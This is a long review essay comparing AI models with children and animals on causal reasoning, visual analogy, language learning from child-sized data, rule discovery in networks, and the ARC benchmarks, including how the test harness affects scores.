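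In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let language models explore for themselves. The models reliably identified OR rules but often missed AND rules, even when the evidence for them was equally strong or stronger. This held across model families, sizes and prompts. The models answered more like adults than children, possibly because they had learned adult habits of reasoning from their training data. GX-Chen and colleagues greatly reduced the bias without retraining by sampling many hypotheses from a model and eliminating those that the evidence ruled out. The models could therefore come up with AND rules, but gave them too little weight without this help.

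Language models do not resemble adults in every kind of causal reasoning. Suppose a car won't start, and the cause could be a flat battery or an empty tank. If the driver finds that the tank is empty, she has less reason to suspect the battery. People usually adjust their estimates too little after such discoveries. In the problems used for *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), learning whether the second cause was present changed people's estimate for the first by only about ten percentage points. Most of the language models changed theirs by much more, as they should have.

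Samiei and colleagues let six models choose their own tests, as one group of adults had. Each model played 24 games under each rule, and succeeded in a game only if it named both the rule and exactly the right objects.

| Learner | Successes with an AND rule | Successes with an OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
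| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Both adults and models did worse with an AND rule, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remained below the "top" human participants, but no model could have beaten this group because it was defined as the people who got everything right. In the AND games that they won, GPT-5 used about ten tests on average and adults about eleven. The models' figures are less informative than they look because the 24 games were six arrangements of objects, each played four times at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answers every time.

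In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always got both rules right. But the model's instructions named both rules before it started, whereas the people in the nexiom study learned about them only after they had finished testing. The model therefore didn't have to think of an AND rule itself, which is part of what the experiments with children measure.

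Alderete and colleagues, who work for the company Amigo AI, also designed a harder game in which the rule changed partway through. At first, two blocks together lit the box. After they had lit it three times, only a different block worked. The instructions didn't mention that the rule could change. Without the extra software that Alderete and colleagues were developing, the model still gave the right answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of the 14 failures, it answered before it had seen any result under the new rule. It was right in 79 of the 81 games in which it did see one. When the new rule required three particular blocks at once, it was right in 80% of the games in which it saw such a result.

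They write that no system tested earlier had been shown to revise the kinds of hypothesis it considered when those proved inadequate. Their own plain model seems to have done this to some extent, since it had to infer that a rule could change, although the new rule was of a kind named in its instructions.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines how well models choose their tests, which a success rate doesn't show. It has models alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns, and compares how many of their tests are compatible and incompatible with their current guess. The choice of tests matters because someone who believes that the box needs blocks A and B together, and tests only combinations that contain both, will never discover that A is enough by itself.

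### New uses for familiar objects

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik also studied whether children and machines could find new uses for everyday objects. In one problem, somebody has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices are a coffee lid, which people associate with sleeves but wouldn't help; a plant pot, which looks quite different but would protect the hand; and an irrelevant succulent. In a separate part of the study, participants said which object went best with the sleeve, and the expected answer was the lid.

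By 2023 the researchers had tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults. When asked which objects went together, the children gave the expected answer 88% of the time and the adults 85%. When they had to solve the problem, the children chose the useful object 85% of the time and the adults 96%. The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, text-davinci-003, Claude, FLAN-T5 and BLOOMZ. The models did almost as well as people at identifying which objects went together, but were much worse at solving the problems, where they tended to choose the lid again. The image generator DALL-E 2 could draw people using ordinary tools, but did badly when the description mentioned an unusual one.

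Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from a large amount of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. The words "lid" and "coffee" often occur together, but choosing the pot requires thinking about what it can do. These results are out of date, since all the models are from 2023 or earlier. The coffee problem has also been in print since then, so a newer model that chooses the pot may have been trained on the answer. Researchers would need new problems to test such a model properly.

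### Visual analogies

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) compared children and machines on analogies between pictures of toys and household objects. For example, a picture might show a toy doubling in size. Participants first say what changed, such as colour, size or number. Those who answer correctly then say how it changed, for example whether the toy grew or shrank. Finally, all participants see a new object and choose which of three pictures shows it after the same change. Guessing would be right 25% of the time at the first stage and 33% at the other two.

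The researchers gave ten problems each to 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and o1, and two smaller models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. Adults were almost perfect. GPT-4V, o1 and MANTIS were better than the children at recognising that a colour had changed or an object had rotated. But the models did worse at each later stage, whereas the children could usually apply a change they had described to a new object. The best model, o1, did worse than the children with reflections and changes in number. Giving the models worked examples or asking them to reflect on their answers did not help.

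A model could fail such a test because it can't reason about the change or because it can't see the pictures properly. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS reported a change every time nothing had changed between two pictures, which suggests poor vision. Even when the researchers told the models the correct rule in words, the models often chose the wrong picture for rotations, reflections and changes in number, so their difficulty was not only in working out the rule. They may have been unable to apply it or to see which of the three pictures was, say, a mirror image. Describing the three pictures in words as well would be one way to find out.

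Vision and language develop separately in children, which is another reason to test them separately. *BabyVision* (2026) notes that infants can follow a moving object behind a screen before they can talk, and that children trace paths and complete patterns by drawing before they can explain their solutions. A model's verbal answer may likewise understate what it can see, so *BabyVision* lets models answer some problems with a picture.

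The researchers tested the December 2024 version of o1, and nobody seems to have published a KiVA comparison with 2026 models.

### Matching the task to the learner

Psychologists have long known that children can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) gives the example of false beliefs. Children usually start answering questions about another person's false belief correctly between the ages of three and five, but experiments that demand less language suggest that even 15-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs. A machine may likewise fail because of a test's wording, as it did in some of the errors with Ullman's transparent bag.

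In KiVA, the three-stage questions affected the results. When the researchers dropped the first two questions, the children became worse at choosing the final picture and the adults took longer. The model o1 became better with reflections but worse with rotations. Identical instructions may therefore help one learner and hinder another. A fairer comparison would use the instructions that suit each learner best, provided that they don't give away the answer. *Hypothesis Generation and Inductive Inference in Children and Language Models* makes the tasks more alike by having both children and language-model agents interact with a box to find a hidden cause.

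In blicket games, researchers can choose the blickets at random each time, so a model can't have memorised which blocks matter. It may still have read papers that explain the two rules and how to test for them. A model that uses this knowledge to find the right blocks has solved the problem, but it hasn't invented the method, as a four-year-old may have to. Using an unfamiliar name such as "nexiom" makes the model less likely to rely on what it has read, but the model can still recognise the game.

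Even a fair test shows only what a particular machine can't do yet. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that LaMDA did worst at causal reasoning, and suggested that some causal learning "cannot simply be learned from language". Two years later, GPT-5 found AND rules more often than most adults, which shows that a machine can learn to do such tasks without a body or a childhood. This doesn't quite refute the paper's suggestion, because engineers had also trained GPT-5 with rewards, and in the nexiom game it could make its own tests.

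### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people should not think of large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and with markets and bureaucracies, which summarise and reorganise information. A market price, for example, sums up what many buyers and sellers know without explaining any of it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the people who rated the model's outputs during training.

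On this view, cultural technologies are useful only because people also perceive the world, act on it, revise their theories and choose new goals. If nobody innovated, there would be nothing worth imitating. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models only sample and generate text and images, and have "no conception of truth and falsity", which is why they make things up. They write that making the models larger will not change this. But they attribute the limit to the method, and see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not find things out as people do, since human brains do it.

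The argument has changed little since. *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell, who acknowledged in August 2025 that the models had improved but stood by the thesis. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

### Whether a cultural technology can make discoveries

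In the December 2025 interview, Cowen objected that the *Science* article did not consider reasoning models, which could prove some theorems and were making minor scientific discoveries. Gopnik replied that reasoning models work the same way as other models. She said the web contains many examples of people solving problems step by step, and a model can find a general pattern in those steps and reproduce it in a new problem. She compared this to a child learning the procedure for multiplication.

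This is a good description of a model that has only learned to predict text. But reasoning models also learn from rewards, which can strengthen steps that no person wrote down. In mathematics and coding, the reward can depend on whether the answer is right, not only on whether people like it. This weakens Gopnik's claim in the same interview that models make things up because their training doesn't aim at truth. Her claim is still fair where human approval is the only check on a model's answers.

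Someone can also discover something new by reusing a pattern. A student who learns proof by contradiction from a book and then uses it to prove a new theorem has made a discovery. Cowen said that GPT-5 could beat most human economists at a problem he had just invented. Gopnik asked whether it would have a new insight about economics or only apply existing methods. Much of economists' work consists of applying existing methods, so a machine could do a great deal of it without new insights, but it would need them to do the full range.

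She also asked Cowen whether he or the Berkeley library knew more. The library contains far more information, but nobody would call it a scholar. The comparison works less well for a model that can act. When GPT-5 plays the nexiom game, it uses the result of each test to choose the next. The right answer changes from game to game and is not in any library, so the model has to work it out by testing the machine. In this small way it does what Farrell and colleagues say intelligent agents do, though people chose its goal.

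A cultural technology can also be a source of discoveries, so calling a model one doesn't settle whether it can discover anything. A good teacher, for example, passes on what other people know and may also do research. Farrell and colleagues themselves observe that prices and election results go beyond what any individual knows, and suggest that large models might find patterns in human knowledge that no person has seen.

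Gopnik told Cowen she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something about the world that the people around them didn't already know. Cowen said models already did this in biology, but the two did not discuss particular cases. GPT-5's success in the nexiom game would not meet Gopnik's standard, because the researchers already knew the answer. Gopnik was sceptical, but said we would have to see what happened. She also pointed out that robots are far behind language models. A two-year-old with a spoon gets new information by handling real objects, whereas a model in the nexiom game only has to choose from four objects and read whether the machine is on or off.

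## Models trained on the experience of a child

A two-year-old learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs. Some researchers conclude that children start life with knowledge that models lack, while others think children get more out of each experience. Several groups have investigated this question by training networks on roughly what a child hears and sees.

### The size of the gap

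Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day during the first 1,000 days of a child's life. For the eight children they have analysed so far, software transcribed between 6 and 27 million words of speech near each child. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, estimates that someone who encounters 2,000 words an hour will reach about 200 million tokens by adulthood, and that companies train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has therefore received about 100,000 times as much language as that adult, and roughly a million times as much as each of the children.

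Estimates of the ratio of a language model's training data to a child's language input vary with the child's age and the model. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 1,000 to 10,000. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank put it at 10,000 to 100,000 in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), and said in a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, that it was sometimes a million.

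These ratios compare learners that end up knowing different things. A frontier model also learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, which may account for much of the text it needs. A word count also leaves out everything a child sees, touches and does.

### Why the gap matters to the dispute about innate knowledge

Any learner needs some inductive bias, so the dispute over how children learn language is about how specific their bias has to be. According to Raviv and colleagues, nativists think children learn language so quickly because they have innate knowledge of its structure, while emergentists think the speech children hear is rich enough for general learning methods to find that structure.

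Experiments on children can't easily show whether learning grammar requires innate knowledge, because nobody can remove whatever a child was born with. But engineers know what they have built into a network. If a network with no built-in grammar learns a grammatical rule from about as much language as a child hears, then innate grammar is not necessary for learning that rule, though children might still have it. If the network fails, the rule may be impossible to learn without innate knowledge, or that network may just learn badly.

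### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM, which began in 2023, is a contest to train the best language model on about as many words as a child hears. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. Since 2025, entrants have been limited to about ten passes through the text. Models trained on more passes had an advantage in the previous round, and children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times.

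The BabyLM organisers' 100-million-word collection is comparable in size to the language a child encounters, but less than a third of it is speech to children. The rest includes stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that the collection also contained racist and sexualised passages, which the organisers tried to remove for 2026. The limited amount of speech to children may not matter much for grammar. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025), models trained on such speech did not consistently learn grammar better than models trained on Wikipedia.

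The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, understanding of longer passages, and keeping track of which objects are in which box. The 2025 round also measured how closely models resemble people, for example by checking whether they prefer the same past tenses for made-up verbs and how well they predict which words people read slowly.

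*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compares the winners with older methods that the organisers retrained under the same rules. The older methods include GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words.

| Track | Winner, language tasks | Best older method, language tasks | Winner, human-likeness | Best older method, human-likeness |
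|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 | 20.4 | 26.5 |

The new entries improved on older methods only in the smaller track. The abstract in the published proceedings claims progress in the larger track, but these scores contradict it. The most popular idea was to arrange the text from easy to hard, but the best results came from changing the network or what it had to predict. For example, the winner on language tasks in the smaller track hid the words that the model predicted worst, so that it trained on those most.

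On BLiMP, some models trained on 100 million words or fewer did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on far more text. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that BabyLM models had also learned a variety of grammatical constructions, including hard ones. This is good evidence that much of English grammar can be learned without innate knowledge of grammar. It is weaker evidence about toddlers, who speak in sentences long before they have heard 100 million words.

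The small models did much worse outside grammar. They scored below both Llama and people on the tests of longer passages, and they did hardly better than guessing on everyday knowledge. Charpentier and colleagues also gave an award to a paper on the unwritten rules of conversation, such as saying enough and keeping to the point. It found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when someone breaks these rules.

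The small models also could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which large models can do. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the circuits for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at least 25 times the larger track's limit. Large models therefore seem to need a great deal of training data before they can learn a task from a few examples.

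The 2026 round adds a track in which models learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. Its workshop takes place in Budapest at the end of October.

### Learning words from a head camera

A child can hear "ball" while looking at a ball, whereas a model trained on text gets only the word. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child, Sam, wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. If he was awake for eleven hours a day, that is about 1% of his waking hours in that period. The recordings supplied 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances (Dolan, 2024, *AI learns language through the experience of a single child*).

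One part of the network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike otherwise. Sam's parents often talked about things that weren't in view, so many of the pairs were misleading. But "ball" occurred with balls more often than by chance, so the word's numbers gradually moved towards those for pictures of balls.

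To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reports that it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised some examples of objects it had not seen before, but Anna Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, notes that it struggled with objects in unfamiliar scenes.

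The network had no built-in rules about what words mean, so the experiment shows that a learner can pick up the names of some objects by association alone. Nobody tested whether the network could hold a conversation or follow an instruction. It also had an advantage over Sam because it received written words, while a baby has to work out where each word begins and ends in a stream of sound.

Raviv and colleagues tried to remove that advantage. Their program starts with random settings and processes each child's speech in the original order, one day at a time. It first learns to divide sound into units of 20 milliseconds, then to predict the next unit, and it stores sequences that it can reliably predict as words. At the end of each day it processes some earlier speech again, a step based on how sleep may strengthen memories. It learned thousands of words, and its vocabulary grew at about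 the same rate as each child's vocabulary, which parents reported monthly.

That match is less impressive than it seems, because three settings of the program, including the amount of replay, account for the differences between children. The speech was also unusually clear, because Raviv and colleagues generated it from transcripts with a synthetic voice, which removed the background noise. The program learned only the sounds of words such as "spoon", not their meanings.

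### Larger collections of children's video

Sam was one of three infants in the SAYCam collection. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) trains models on 478 hours from all three. BabyView, a newer collection, has more than 800 hours from 31 children. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses it to train networks that match pictures with words, like Vong's, and networks that generate text about pictures.

The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, summarising a WIRED article, reports that leading kinds of model have so far done worse than expected on this footage, which is much messier than the image collections engineers normally use.

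More footage therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, but some of the difficulty may come from the recordings. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) puts the word error rate of BabyView's automatic transcripts at 35%, so a model trained on them gets worse language than the child heard. Even 800 hours is much less time than a toddler has spent awake, and the footage comes from many families' homes. A child who hears the same few people talk about the same toys every day may have an easier task.

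### Chicks and machines with the same visual experience

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with a baby, because chicks walk on their first day and need no parental care. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) draws on an experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and then grew up alone in chambers with screens on two walls. Each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that rocked back and forth, showing a limited range of views. Chicks imprint on such an object and stay near it, as they would with a mother.

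The experimenters then showed the object from 11 new angles, with an unfamiliar object on the other screen. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) explains that the unfamiliar object was the same size and appeared from the angles the chicks were used to, so a chick that only compared images might easily have chosen it. The chicks still tended to stay with the object they knew.

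*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) contrasted this with machines, which typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to recognise objects. But those machines had not had the same experience as the chicks. In the 2023 comparison, researchers trained vision transformers, a common kind of image network, on simulated views from inside the chamber. Like the chicks, the transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles. They used the order of the images in time instead of labels, since two views in quick succession usually show the same thing. Learning to recognise an object from new angles evidently doesn't require innate knowledge of objects or an enormous variety of images.

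By contrast, another experiment gives strong reason to think that chicks have some innate knowledge of objects. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), sixteen chicks grew up in chambers that contained only virtual objects. The chicks expected hidden objects to go on existing, and kept this expectation despite evidence against it. A learner with no initial expectation either way should have followed the evidence. Human babies, who take about a year to walk, may depend more on learning than chicks do.

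### Explanations for children's efficiency

Many psychologists think babies have *core knowledge*, a small set of innate expectations about things such as objects and people. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist quoted in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, says that people are "intelligent from the start" and build on what they already understand. The chicks' continued belief in hidden objects supports this view. The BabyLM models' poor everyday knowledge also fits it, but could equally be due to their lack of visual input.

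Others emphasise that children act and have teachers. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes a framework by Caroline Rowland and colleagues for explaining how children learn language from the people and things around them. A child can point at a dog, hear the word for it, try to say it and get a reply. A network trained on Sam's video learns from the results of his choices but can't control what the camera records.

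The BabyLM competition has tested a crude version of this idea. In 2025 it let a large model teach the small ones. The winning entry wrote endings to stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. According to Gul and colleagues, no entry with a teacher beat the best models that learned from text alone, and no entry that used pictures beat the organisers' own models. But a score for a story is a poor substitute for a parent, and few teams took part. A better test would let one learner choose its experiences and give another a recording of them, as Samiei and colleagues did with adults in the nexiom game.

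Evolution may also have played a role comparable to a model's early training. On this view, a newborn resembles a trained model that is about to learn something new, so comparing only the words that a child and a model have encountered leaves out most of the child's preparation. This is compatible with core knowledge, which would have come from evolution. It would also explain why children can learn from a few examples so early, while BabyLM models cannot.

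Evolution can't have supplied anything like the content of a model's training text, because a human genome holds less than one gigabyte and twenty trillion tokens of English take up roughly 80 terabytes. Our ancestors also had no text to learn from. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning and a few useful expectations, which may need very little space. None of the experiments in this section tests that directly, and nobody knows how to convert generations of natural selection into an equivalent number of words.

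### What kind of limit the gap is

Children learn to talk from less than 100 million words, so nothing in physics or mathematics requires a learner to have trillions. The gap is therefore a limit of method. Even the claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable concerns computing time, not a shortage of examples. Better methods may be possible. DonanımHaber reports that in 2026 Frank's group trained a new kind of model on the same children's video, and that it learned more about how objects move and about cause and effect.

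A model that learns inefficiently can still reach a high level where data are plentiful, as they are for ordinary English. Inefficiency matters more for skills that few people have written about. Patel points out that companies now pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, such as polishing a Word document. Present methods may be too expensive to use for every kind of intellectual work, but a machine that learned like a child could pick up such skills on the job.

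## Controlled tests of whether machines find the rule behind the data

A machine that has only learned patterns in a set of examples may predict as well as one that has found the rule behind them, until they face unfamiliar cases where the rule still applies. Experimenters can tell the difference most easily when they already know the rule, so they often test machines on simulated planets or simple games.

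### A network that predicts orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. He could predict where a planet would be but not explain why. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation does explain it, and it also applies to tides and falling apples. The law gives the force between two bodies of mass m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that could do what Kepler did had also found what Newton found.

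They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were very accurate, even in systems it had not seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet does not move.

According to Newton, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the network's predictions were based on these quantities, it should have been able to learn any simple function of them from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each using a different function of this kind, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits with very different masses, positions and velocities, and different answers for orbits that were nearly the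 same.

They then gave the network the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples produced five different formulas, none Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the mass of one body, not on distance. A much simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times.

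A light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path around a sun, so an orbit reveals little about the strength of the force on the planet, which could make the test unfair. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, and the formula was wrong again.

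The network did well at the task it was trained for without learning one consistent law of force. Its formula changed with every sample, which is the opposite of the hard-to-vary explanation Deutsch requires. But a learner that sees only orbits can predict them from ellipses alone, as Kepler did without finding the law of gravitation. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues did recover that law by training a different kind of network on orbits, with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts by noting that nobody had explained why the transformer failed, but Lemos's success suggests that the failure is a limit of the method used.

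Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment with three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly covered Newton's law. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with numbers for ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The instructions did not identify the numbers as forces. Within each system, the number was a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, but most of the predictions were poor. A model that has learned a law can evidently fail to recognize that it applies.

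### Rules that researchers have found inside networks

Other researchers have examined the inner workings of small networks and found a correct rule there. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add on a 113-hour clock, where the count returns to 0 after 112. It trained on about a third of the possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and got the others wrong, but much later in training it began to get the others right too.

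The network had learned to represent each number as an angle around a circle. It combined the angles of two numbers, θ and φ, using the school formula

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

and a similar one for the sine, then chose the number whose angle matched the total. Going all the way round the circle brings the angle back to where it began, just as the clock returns to 0. This method works for every sum, including those the network never saw. Nobody had programmed it in.

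Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's pieces. The network never saw a board, but Li and colleagues could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers with high accuracy. When they changed those numbers as if a piece had flipped, the network usually predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network used the information about the board rather than merely containing it. Nanda and colleagues later found that the board was easier to read if they labelled each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

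Later results were more mixed. Vafa and colleagues note that a 2024 analysis concluded that an Othello network relied on separate rules of thumb, and another found the same of language models doing arithmetic. In their own tests, networks trained on Othello almost always chose legal moves. But when the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often put some pieces in the wrong place, while the board it drew still had the same legal moves as the real one.

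A simpler example is a walker on a line of five squares who can go left, go right or stay. All three moves are legal on the three middle squares, so a network that has to name a legal next move can treat those squares alike. The networks tended to confuse such squares more than others. Training on legal moves still taught the networks a good deal about Othello boards. A transformer first trained on games learned to tell which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training.

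These findings are consistent with the idea that a network learns about as much of the rule as its task requires. In clock arithmetic, only the full rule gives the right answer to every sum. Modeling orbits as ellipses is enough to predict them, and a partly wrong internal model of the board can be enough to choose a legal move.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

The networks above had thousands or millions of examples from which to find one rule. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, wanted to know how quickly a machine can find a rule that is new to it. If one program needs ten million games to reach a certain standard at chess and another needs a hundred, the second is more intelligent by his definition, although they play equally well. In 2019 he proposed a formula. Leaving out some weights, it is the average over many tasks of

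difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator measures how far the task differs from what the learner has already encountered. Chollet defined these quantities using program lengths, so they are impossible to calculate exactly, as is the Legg–Hutter measure.

ARC is his practical substitute. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the puzzles as coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle gives two to six pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers try to use only knowledge that everyone has, such as that objects can move or touch, so that education gives no advantage.

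Suppose the first "before" grid contains a large red shape, a small blue one and a single green cell, and only the red shape remains in the "after" grid. The rule could be to keep whatever is red or to keep the largest shape. In the second pair, a large blue shape stays and a small red one disappears, which rules out red. The new grid has a large yellow shape and several small shapes in other colours, so the answer is the yellow shape alone. Neither pair contains yellow, so a solver who had only learned which colours to keep could not work out the answer.

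*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20% until 2024. Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-2, which combines several rules in one puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that the winner of the 2025 contest, which limited entrants to very little computing power, scored 24% on a private set of puzzles.

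When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it means that at least two people solved each puzzle in two attempts or fewer. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 64% on a public set of the original ARC puzzles. The best models therefore do better than a typical person, but not better than a group that can pool its answers.

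A high score also does not require a general reasoner. Cognizant's researchers trained a network with only 75 million adjustable numbers on ARC data alone. Training and solving together took about four hours on one chip, and the network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. It cannot do anything else. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger apply Solomonoff's idea on a small scale. Their program searches for the short programs that best compress the examples, without using a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle, and anyone can read the rules it finds.

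### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it tests whether a player can explore, build a model of the game, work out the goal and plan. Nobody tells the player the aim or what the buttons do, so the player has to find out by trying things.

In a game called cd82, the screen shows a container of paint and, in the top left corner, a small picture. One button turns the container and another pours the paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to copy the picture, and that the container must face the right way before the paint is poured. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had found out what both buttons did by its sixth move, but never worked out how to use them together to copy the picture. In another game,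 which was about combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 saw something like a bat and bricks and decided that it was playing the arcade game Breakout.

The score rewards players who learn from few moves. If a game has L levels and the player completes the first k of them, the formula in *Schema* (2026) is

score = min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ l , Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l · min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) / Σₗ₌₁ᴸ l )

Here hₗ is the number of actions people needed on level l, and aₗ is the number the machine needed. In a game with five levels, a machine that completes only the first three, as efficiently as people do, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as people on those levels, it scores only 10%. A low score can therefore mean that the machine wasted moves, failed to finish, or both. At launch, hₗ came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any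 AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize now uses the median of the players who completed the level.

The table gives the leading scores on the foundation's standard set-up, which uses 55 games that it does not publish.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as rescored in April) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

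In July, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the 7.8% both scandalously bad and scandalously good, because it was a tiny score for games that people enjoy but almost twenty times GPT-5.5's. He said that if the trend simply continued, machines would master the test by the end of the year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on the news site Paktechstan, reports that in December Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

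### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that shows the model the screen and carries out its moves. ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model came out, each from a different harness.

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it became too long, so the model had to work out the game again from what remained. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

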